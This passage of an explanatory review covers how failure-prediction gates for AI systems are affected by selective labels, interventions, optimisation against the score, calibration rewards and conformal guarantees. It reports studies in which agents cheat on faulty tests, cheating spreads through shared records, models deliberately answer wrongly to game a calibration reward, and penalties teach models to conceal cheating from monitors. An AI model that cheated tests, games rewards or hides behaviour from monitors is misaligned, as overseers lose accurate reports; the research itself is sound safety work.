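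Valdrighi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model from one round of robust retraining can be from the one that retraining on full outcomes would have produced. The limit is smaller when the gate blocks fewer cases, when the bounds on those cases are narrower, and when the loss has more curvature. Errors can build up over many rounds. How much they build up depends on εβ/γ, the factor by which each round of ordinary retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model. If this factor is 0.5, the long-run distance is at most twice the one-round limit, and if it is 0.9, at most ten times.

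This keeps robust retraining near the stable model but does not guarantee that it converges. The retraining theorem requires the gradient of the loss to change gradually from one case to the next. The bounds can jump, because an operator might know a lot about one applicant and nothing about another who is almost identical. The gradient can then jump too, in which case the theorem does not apply.

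### The lending experiment

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, using credit scores and repayment rates from US data. The lender approved applicants with a predicted repayment chance of at least 50%, and a penalty discouraged differences in scores between Black and white applicants. After each round, credit scores rose for people who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others.

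By the end, the bounds for rejected applicants ran from about 0.16 to 0.24 on average. Robust retraining ended at a distance of 0.212 from the stable model, closer than any other method without full outcomes. Its average loss of 0.336 nearly matched that of a lender who saw every outcome. Eventually, deploying a new model raised the loss by less than 0.0001, so the cycle of retraining and deployment had nearly stabilized in this simulation.

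Training on the last three rounds of approved loans gave nearly the same loss as training on the latest round alone, even though pooling old data stopped the threshold from cycling in the gaming example. A method that weighted the approved cases performed very poorly, possibly because it needs every applicant to have some chance of approval.

The main experiment gave the lender the correct limit of 0.15 on how quickly repayment chances vary. A real lender could not work this out from approved loans, because two populations could match on every approved applicant and differ completely on the rest. Valdrighi and colleagues also estimated the limit by approving 2,000 applicants at random, and got 0.287, nearly twice the true value. Using this estimate increased the distance from the stable model to 0.363 but raised the loss by only 0.001. Rough bounds may be good enough, but even this method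 needed outcomes from some people the lender would normally have rejected.

### When a warning works

A blocked case has no recorded outcome. If someone fixes the case and the system then runs, the log records an outcome, but it is misleading because it reflects that person's help. Suppose the system fails on 40% of one kind of request, and the gate sends these requests to a person who adds missing facts before the system runs. If this cuts the failure rate to 10%, the log will show 100 failures in 1,000 cases. A predictor retrained on that log will score such requests at 0.1, so a gate with a threshold of 0.2 will let the next 1,000 through without help, and 400 will fail.

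Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse this problem in medicine in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. In their example, a model correctly identifies a drug as a risk factor for emergency hospital admission. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, and fewer of those patients need emergency care. If researchers then train a new model on the original prescriptions and the later admissions, it will underestimate the drug's danger.

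In their mathematical model, a higher score always leads to more intervention, which lowers the risk. Successive scores for the same kind of patient therefore either settle on one value or end up alternating between two, as in the forecast loop with a negative slope.

Even if the score settles, patients may get worse care. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. The score might settle at 30%, and doctors would then give a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The prediction would be accurate, but the patient would be worse off than with full treatment.

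Rescued cases can also make a better model look worse. In a simulation, Liley and colleagues compared a crude model that gave only two possible scores with a logistic regression that had exactly the right form for the original risks. Error was the average gap between the predicted and true probabilities. The crude model's error was 0.124. The regression's error was 0.056 when nobody acted on the scores, but 0.197 when it was trained on data from people whose care had depended on the crude model. An operator who compared 0.124 with 0.197 would wrongly conclude that the new method was worse. The simulated interventions were large and changed abruptly between the two scores, which a smooth regression cannot fit well.

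In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the problem with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. They set each model to flag 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome and measured its specificity, the share of other patients it left unflagged.

| Simulated use | Effect |
|---|---|
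| Retraining a mortality model once after use | Lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney injury model was in use | Lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Using both models at once | Each cut the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Separate models can interfere with each other because preventing one problem may also prevent another. The University of Michigan account *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* gives the example of a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis and therefore some of the deaths sepsis would have caused. Those patients' records then distort any later model of mortality. An operator who adds a second failure predictor to an AI system could have the same problem.

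The ranges are wide because Vaid and colleagues varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatments worked. They note that hospitals rarely know either in advance. The study shows how much damage retraining could do under various assumptions, but not how much it has done in real hospitals.

Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record when doctors use a model. An AI operator can do this fairly easily by logging each warning, the original request and any changes a person made. The operator can then exclude rescued cases from the training data. This removes the misleading outcomes, but it also leaves no outcomes for those cases, which is the selective labels problem again.

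### Releasing a random sample

The simplest way to learn about blocked cases is to guess their outcomes from similar accepted ones. Lenders call this reject inference. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, developed a version of it for credit scoring and found that it could improve the scores only modestly. They had more success correcting the way lenders evaluate a model. Both approaches depend on assumptions about rejected applicants that data on accepted applicants cannot confirm.

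If failures are tolerable, an operator can get real evidence by letting the system act on a random sample of blocked cases. To estimate a failure rate of about 25% to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the sample needs

n = 1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² ≈ 288 cases.

In the running example, releasing 288 of the 1,000 cases scored between 0.2 and 0.3 would cause about 72 failures and raise the failure rate among all acted-on cases from 10% to 11.9%. If only about 29 of them failed, the operator would know that the gate was much too strict for these cases. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would take four times as many cases and cause about 288 failures.

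A sample of 288 from all 8,000 blocked cases would be less useful and more harmful. About 173 would fail, and only about 36 would have scores between 0.2 and 0.3, where a small change in the threshold would matter. An operator who suspects the predictor is wrong about high-scoring cases would still need to release some of them.

The gate should make the random choice once per task, not once per attempt. If every blocked submission with a score between 0.2 and 0.3 had a separate 28.8% chance of release, 82% of users who tried up to five times would get through. The sample would also overrepresent persistent users.

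Rescued cases call for a similar approach, which Liley and colleagues call a hold-out set. Researchers choose a random group of patients whose scores are never calculated, so the score cannot influence their care, and train the next model on that group alone. These patients lose any benefit the score would have brought. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a hold-out set can still be the more ethical choice, because it limits the harm to one group, whereas a badly updated score affects everyone.

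They also work out how large the group should be. A larger group makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without a score. Under their assumptions about how accuracy improves with more data, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many patients need a group only twice as large. For a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, they considered about 400,000 pregnancies over five years. The best size was 10,271, or about 2.6%, by one method and 13,313 by another. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was almost the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164. These figures rely partly on synthetic data because the original patient records were not public.

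### Testing without acting, and asking people

An operator can sometimes run the system on a blocked case and check the result without letting anyone use it. This works well for maths problems with known answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a test of this kind on language models trained with different penalties for wrong answers. The model with the largest penalty, which lost 10 points for a wrong answer and gained 1 for a right one, declined to answer about a third of the problems in a maths benchmark. A model trained with no penalty, which almost always answered, got 75.2% of those problems right.

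That figure doesn't necessarily mean that the strict model declined too often. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. At 75.2% accuracy, answering all the declined problems would have lost points on average, although some were probably easy enough to attempt. The two models were also trained differently, so the strict one might not have got the same answers right.

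Running the system privately takes computing time and requires a reliable way to judge the results. Private testing is harder with agents, because an operator can inspect a proposed command and still may not know what it would do to a customer's files. A test environment can show some of the consequences, but only as far as it resembles the real one. A private test also cannot show whether a user would have noticed and corrected a mistake.

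Where no automatic check exists, people can review what the system would have done. Having a reviewer complete the blocked task shows only that a person could do it. In medicine, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about patients whose recovery went unobserved because of treatment decisions. Because the guesses may be wrong, it evaluates predictions for those patients separately from predictions for patients with known outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead use consistency among experts to fill in some of the missing outcomes, which could reproduce any mistake the experts share.

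Reviewers' mistakes can bias the estimated failure rate no matter how many cases they review. Suppose 25% of blocked cases would fail if released, and reviewers misjudge 10% of the failures and 10% of the successes. They will report a failure rate of 30%, and reviewing more cases will make the operator more confident in that wrong figure. Releasing even a small random sample of the reviewed cases, where this is safe, would let the operator measure the reviewers' error rates and correct for them.

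## What happens when developers or models are optimised against the failure score?

A developer who builds a product on a gated AI system can write a hundred versions of a prompt template, run the predictor on each and ship the one with the lowest failure score. A company that trains models can also adjust the model itself until its failure scores fall. Both methods select for low scores, so they find prompts and models whose risk the predictor underestimates as well as ones that are less likely to fail.

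### Picking the best of a hundred templates

Suppose the predictor's estimate of a template's quality is the true quality plus an error. A higher estimate means a lower failure score. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up to 2, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 100 estimates averages about 3.5.

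Because quality and error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given sum. The winning template is therefore only about 1.8 above average, and the rest of its apparent advantage is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula: if quality has variance V and error has variance E, the true advantage is V/(V + E) times the apparent one.

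| Templates tried | Apparent quality of the winner | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

In this model, trying more templates always helps, but the gap between apparent and true quality widens too.

The same calculation works for failure rates. Suppose the templates' true failure rates average 25% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the predictor's errors have the same standard deviation. The template with the lowest predicted failure rate out of 100 will appear to fail 14.4% of the time but actually fail 19.7% of the time. Half of the apparent drop is improvement and half is gaming, even though the developer may not have meant to fool anyone.

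If all the templates really fail 25% of the time, the whole drop in the score comes from gaming. Each template then has about a 5% chance of an average score below 0.2, so with 100 templates there is a 99% chance that at least one scores that low. Users who keep rewording a blocked request exploit the same kind of error, but a developer's choice of template affects every request the product sends.

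An operator could correct for selection by shrinking each template's apparent advantage, by half in the first example. The right amount depends on how much the templates really differ. A predictor calibrated on many different products will shrink the advantages too little when it scores a hundred near-identical versions of one product, because most of the difference between their scores is error.

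Rescoring the winning template on new requests helps if the error came from scoring too few requests the first time, but a predictor that consistently underestimates the risk of some phrase in the template will repeat its mistake. The operator would then have to run the system and count failures.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

Gao and colleagues tested what happens when developers optimise against a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

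Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the small model scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to these curves using d, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far optimisation has moved the distribution of answers from where it started. For best-of-n, d² is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score is

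R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks when d is α/(2β) and is back to its starting level when d is α/β. They chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage.

In the normal model above, trying more templates cannot lower the winner's average true quality, because the errors are never extreme enough to outweigh the gains in quality. But it can if a few templates have very large errors. Suppose 1% of templates contain a phrase that gives them an unbeatable score, although their true quality is only average. The winner's average true quality is 0.98 with 10 templates and 1.07 with 30, but it falls to 0.65 with 100 and almost to zero with 1,000, because at least one of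 1,000 templates almost certainly contains the phrase.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results well, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true score. Correcting for a tendency to favour long answers did not stop the over-optimisation.

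In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the largest achievable gain grows with the square root of either log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data, or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the best gains closely, though in several tests a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

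If the limit were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. The theory also implies that a longer search stays worthwhile only if the data grow at least in proportion to the number of candidates. A developer can generate another thousand templates in an afternoon, but an operator may need months to collect a thousand more failures.

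None of these experiments included a gate. They measured average quality under a reward model, whereas an operator cares about the share of acted-on cases that fail. They show that a learned score can become misleading under optimisation even if it was accurate on ordinary answers, which is a reason to expect the same of a failure score. An operator can't use them to work out how many templates a developer could safely try.

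### How rewards for guessing change the confidence signal

Some gates use the model's own signs of doubt, such as low stated confidence or a refusal to answer. Training can change these signs even if nobody is trying to get past a gate.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because of the way developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Kalai and colleagues proved that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth could give partial credit. A version of this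 work appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

One proposal is to state a penalty for wrong answers in each test's instructions. To match a gate with a failure threshold of t, the penalty should be (1 − t)/t points. With a threshold of 0.2, the penalty is 4 points, so an answer with failure probability s is worth (1 − s) − 4s = 1 − 5s points on average, which is positive only when s is below 0.2.

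Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A gate fitted to the earlier model's probabilities would therefore have needed refitting, even though the questions were the same.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the documents needed to answer them. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. The trained model's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.37, and its confidence was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Both results fit a model whose stated confidence is always close to 100%.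 A gate that relied on that confidence would have let nearly every answer through, and about 37% of them would have been wrong.

The model was already badly overconfident on these questions before training. But on six other sets of questions, ordinary training increased the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46 and barely changed accuracy.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. The model states a confidence q with each answer, and it loses the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

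p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The part in brackets is smallest when q equals p, so the model gets the highest reward by reporting its confidence honestly. The reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Training with this reward gave almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA, 62.1%, but cut the calibration error to 0.03. The confidence scores also became useful for ranking answers, with an AUC of 0.69. On the other six sets, the calibration error was 0.21, much better than 0.46, but an average error of 21 percentage points is still too large for a gate with a threshold of 0.2. A separate classifier trained to predict the ordinary model's mistakes also transferred poorly, with calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and uses the confidence a model expresses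 both during its reasoning and in its final answer.

A small change to the reward can favour wrong answers. If the penalty for poor calibration counts double, a model that has probability p of answering correctly and states p as its confidence receives an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so on a hard question the model does better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, for which the reward is zero.

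Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models learn to do this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions of varying difficulty. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone, 20.3% with the reward that Damani and colleagues used, and 9.6% with the double penalty. On the easiest questions, the double penalty reduced accuracy only from 62.7% to 53.0%. It reduced accuracy almost to zero on one set of maths problems and had hardly any effect on another.

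An operator might not notice this behaviour, because the gate blocks the deliberately wrong answers. In theory, the model gives up only on questions it would probably have got wrong anyway, and a gate with a threshold of 0.2 would have blocked those answers too. Coverage and the failure rate among answers that pass the gate could therefore both look normal. The loss would appear when a reviewer opened a blocked case and found "Unknown" instead of a draft with a 40% chance of being right.

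Tan and colleagues also compared several rewards that don't encourage deliberate errors. Some tended to leave models more overconfident than others did, so the same stated confidence can imply different risks in two models trained on the same questions.

Current commercial models differ greatly in how readily they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers and reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 59%. The firm's October report on Gemini 4 Carbon gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's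 Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The most accurate model is not necessarily the best at declining to answer. On the scoreboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but ranked third on the overall index, behind the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 50% of the remaining questions and the second on 11%, and both decline to answer the others. Then 25% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 7% of the second's. An operator who replaced the second model with the first could more than triple the error rate among answers without any change in accuracy, unless the gate caught the extra guesses. These results do not show why the models differ, because the companies have not published enough about their training to separate the effect of grading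 from other causes.

When models are trained against a monitor, penalties for cheating can also teach them to conceal it, according to earlier research summarised in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026).

### Training a model to fail predictably

Optimisation can also make a model's failures easier to predict. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, study failures so rare that a test before release may not contain one. They start from a method by Jones and colleagues that uses the worst cases in a small test to forecast the worst case in a large deployment.

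The method gives every task a risk score. It then takes the ten highest scores from the test and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of tasks that score above each one. Suppose one task in 10 scores above 1 and one in 100 scores above 2. If the line continues, one in 10,000 will score above 4, even though the test was too small to include such a task.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that this forecast usually overestimates risk. The dangerous exception occurs when the test misses a rare type of task that fails badly. The forecast is then too low because the line reflects only ordinary tasks.

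They solve this by changing the model. In each training step, they randomly split a pool of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They make the forecast from the test set and compare it with the worst scores in the simulated deployment. The training loss, which they call the forecastability loss, is a weighted sum of the squared differences. Both the forecast and the real scores depend on the model's parameters, so training can adjust the model to bring them closer together.

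The first version of this loss often made models predictable by making them worse, because a model can make a failure forecast that is too high accurate by failing more. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any part of an update that would raise the risk of failure on a task, and added a penalty to preserve the model's other abilities.

In the first experiment, a small language model had to keep secret a one-word password in its instructions. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, and a few were attack strings optimised by computer. After training, the squared forecast error on passwords the model had not seen was about 60 times smaller than before. Training the model only to leak less made the worst prompt equally safe, but it reduced the forecast error less than 20-fold and changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations over 100 times as much.

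The second experiment used a program that finds its way across a small grid. About 0.15% of the grids were full of traps, so a test set usually contained none, while a deployment contained about three on average. The new method cut the program's worst-case loss by more than two-thirds and reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, but ordinary training on the same tasks reduced that error 15-fold. The new method did better on the forecast only after a further correction to the forecasts, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

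Both experiments are small, and the researchers built the rare failures into them. The improvement was smaller in a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, mainly because the forecasts were already better. The method also forecasts the worst case across many tasks, so it doesn't score each request for a gate.

This method and the calibration rewards both compare predictions with what the model really does, so a model can't do well by fooling the predictor. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, optimised the language model only against the predicted score. The main lesson for gates is that an operator who wants a model that works well with one should train it on real outcomes. That training covers only the kinds of task in the training pool, so a new type of attack could still produce failures that the forecast misses.

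### Interrupting an agent partway through a task

When a gate blocks an agent's action, the agent has to continue from there. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accurate failure predictions help in that situation.

A small critic model, trained to predict at each step whether an agent would fail its task, ranked failing runs above successful ones with an AUC of 0.94 on 1,372 held-out examples. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.6, the critic either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. The tests covered three agents on HotpotQA, GAIA (a set of tasks for general assistants) and ALFWorld (a simulation of household chores). The table gives each agent's success rate first without the critic, then with the version of the critic that worked best.

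| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Even the best version never improved results on HotpotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost more than 25 percentage points on each. The gains on ALFWorld were small, and the researchers treat the largest, 2.8 points, more as evidence that the effect is positive than as an estimate of its size.

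Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with three quantities. Let f be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of those failures that interruptions rescue, and d the share of successes that they ruin. The change in the success rate is

f × r − (1 − f) × d,

which is positive only if f is greater than d/(r + d). For an agent that fails on 10% of its tasks, interruptions have to rescue failures at more than nine times the rate at which they ruin successes.

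They suggest measuring these quantities in a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the critic. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and interruptions rescued 12% of failures and ruined 56% of successes. At those rates, the critic should help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and it did help in the full test of 202 tasks. But an 11% success rate yields only five or six successes in 50 tasks, so the 56% is based on very few cases. The researchers checked the pilot's prediction only on ALFWorld, and they doubt that its estimates would apply to a different kind of task.

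A better predictor would not have solved the problem. On HotpotQA, Qwen succeeded in 49% of runs when interrupted at random steps, as often as the critic interrupted it, and in 51% with the critic in the same test. Perfect predictions, with interruptions only in runs that would otherwise have failed, would have added 4 to 8 percentage points. Letting the agent finish two attempts and always choosing the better one would have added 7 to 11. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when agents often abandoned an answer that was already right.

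The study shows that an accurate critic can lower these agents' success rates when it interrupts them in these two simple ways. This suggests that an operator should test the agent with the gate switched on, and retest it after any change to the agent. The finding applies most directly to gates that send an agent back to try something else, such as Anthropic's check on its coding agent. A gate that stops the task and hands it to a person does not depend on the agent's ability to recover.

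Success rates also leave out how bad each failure is. If a gate prevents an agent from deleting a customer's files, the operator may accept a few more unfinished tasks.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents work in teams, one agent's success at getting past a check can change what the others submit. Vaid ran 17 experiments on this with programming problems that each included a faulty test. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

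Working alone, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap could come from problems on which the whole team was likely to cheat, so Vaid also ran experiments that controlled what the record contained. With one accepted cheat in the record instead of none, GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

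The starting figure of 44% is much higher than 7% because those agents had also read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated without it.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent later ones. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unmarked and 82% when it was marked as accepted.

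Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record), but the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30% were cheating three rounds after the first exposure, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

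These results suggest that one wrong pass by a gate can lead to many more. Suppose each of 16 agents has a 4% chance of cheating before seeing a teammate do it and a 94% chance afterwards. If they choose independently in the first round, there is a 48% chance that at least one of them cheats. If the gate accepts any first-round cheat and everyone sees it, the expected cheating rate in the second round is 47%, averaged over first rounds with and without a cheat, whereas an operator who had tested the agents one at a time would have expected 4%.

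The rates in that calculation come from problems that could be passed only by cheating, which are rare in real tests. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and studied only programming, so we can't tell from the results how often such a spread begins in ordinary use. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

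## Can a guaranteed error rate survive the response?

An operator may want to promise its customers a maximum error rate, but a test on past cases gives only an estimate. Conformal methods can turn such a test into a guarantee, even if the predictor is poor. The standard version requires future cases to resemble past ones, so the guarantee can fail if using the predictor to control deployment changes the cases it judges.

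### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration starts with past cases whose outcomes the operator knows. Each case gets a nonconformity score, which is high when the predictor gave the true outcome a low probability. If s is the predicted probability of failure, the nonconformity score can be 1 − s when the system failed and s when it succeeded. A failure that the predictor gave a probability of 0.1 would then have a nonconformity score of 0.9.

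With 99 past cases and a target of 95%, the operator uses the 95th smallest nonconformity score as a cutoff. For a new case, the prediction set contains each outcome ("fail" or "succeed") whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that the set contains the true outcome, called the set coverage, is therefore at least 95%.

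The argument assumes that the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging source meet this condition. The predictor doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one will produce many sets that are useless because they contain both outcomes.

Suppose prediction sets contain the true outcome in at least 95% of cases, and a gate lets the system act only when the set excludes "fail". Whenever the system acts and fails, the set has missed the true outcome, so this can happen in at most 5% of all cases, or 500 out of 10,000. If the system acts on 20% of cases, or 2,000, up to 500 of those could fail. That is a failure rate of up to 25% among the cases it acts on, even though the sets still have 95% coverage overall.

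The real failure rate among cases acted on may be much lower than the guaranteed limit. With the evenly spread, calibrated scores of the running example, this gate would act on cases scored below about 0.22, and 11% of those would fail. Only half of the 5% of misses are failures the system acted on, and the rest are blocked cases that would have succeeded. An operator relying on the guarantee alone could promise only that the failure rate would be at most 22%. To promise 10%, it would need a set coverage of 99%, and the system would then act on only 10% of cases. With a score threshold of 0.2, the system would act on 20% of cases, and the real failure rate would be 10%.

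*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which concerns tool calls by language models, shows that a limit on the average failure rate over all cases can allow a higher rate in a subgroup, up to the limit divided by the subgroup's share of cases. A 5% overall limit therefore allows up to 50% in a group that makes up a tenth of cases. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single threshold was meant to keep the average error below 10%. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, error in individual groups exceeded that limit in 47% of resampled trials.

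### Why the failure rate behind the gate is harder to guarantee

An operator could try to guarantee the failure rate among the answers the gate accepts directly. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines this rate as the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of accepted answers. A 10% target allows, on average, at most one accepted error for every nine accepted correct answers.

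This total can go up or down as the threshold rises, because each newly accepted answer may be right or wrong. The number of failures the system acts on can only rise. An operator who picks the loosest threshold that passes on a sample therefore tends to pick one that passed by chance. Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which an earlier method of this kind misses its target even though all the cases come from the same source. Small errors also matter more when the system acts on few cases. If the total exceeds zero by 0.01 per case on average and the system acts on 20% of cases, the failure rate can be 5 percentage points above the target.

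The proposed method starts from a threshold shown to be safe on a separate sample, then loosens it to accept a limited number of extra cases. In the running example, the safety margin is largest at a threshold of 0.1, where 5% of acted-on cases fail. With 10,000 calibration cases and a target failure rate of 10%, the simpler of the method's two conditions would let the operator act on only 1,042 cases instead of 1,000, although acting on 2,000 would still meet the target. A looser starting threshold would cover more cases but leave less margin. In tests on three sets of questions, the method accepted more answers than the starting threshold alone, but it was very conservative when the margin was small.

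### What happens when the cases change

A guarantee can survive a change in the cases, but in a weaker form. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows that the average loss can exceed its limit by at most the total variation distance between the old and new cases. In the running example, gaming moves 1,000 of 10,000 requests to a score of 0.2, so this distance is 10 percentage points. Acted-on failures made up 2% of all cases before the gaming, so they can make up at most 12% afterwards. Coverage is now 30%, so the bound allows up to 40% of acted-on cases to fail. The actual rate is 15%, so the bound is correct but too loose to be much use.

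Recalibrating on newly labelled cases removes the extra term if the cases don't change again. But users will respond to the recalibrated threshold too. This is why the threshold in the earlier example kept falling by 0.01 a round and still missed its target nearly every time.

An operator can still get a valid estimate of the failure rate by leaving the gate unchanged. Once users have finished adjusting, and if nothing else is changing, the next cases follow the same distribution as the latest ones, however strong the response was. If 15% of 3,000 acted-on cases fail, the operator knows the current failure rate to within about 1.3 percentage points, but not what the rate would be at any other threshold.

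### Loosening the gate in small steps

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for moving between thresholds without exceeding a risk limit on the way. For a gate, the risk is the share of all cases that are acted on and fail.

The operator starts by sending every case to a person, so the risk is zero. In each round it collects a sample of cases under the current threshold, t, and calculates a cautious forecast for every looser threshold, t′:

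forecast risk = risk of t′ on the current cases + sampling margin + τ(t′ − t).

The sampling margin allows for an unrepresentative sample. The last term allows for users' response to the threshold, and τ is the most the operator thinks that response could raise the risk per unit change in the threshold. The operator deploys the loosest threshold whose forecast risk is within the limit, waits for users to respond, and repeats the process. It stops when the next step would loosen the threshold by less than a minimum set in advance.

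Suppose acted-on failures may make up at most 5% of all cases, the threshold is now 0.10, and users can game their risk scores down by 0.1. Requests with a real risk of up to 0.20 get through, and acted-on failures make up 2% of all cases. An operator who allows 1 percentage point for sampling error but nothing for users' response would raise the threshold to 0.28, where the current cases suggest a failure rate of 3.9%. Users would then adjust, and the rate would be 7.2%, above the limit.

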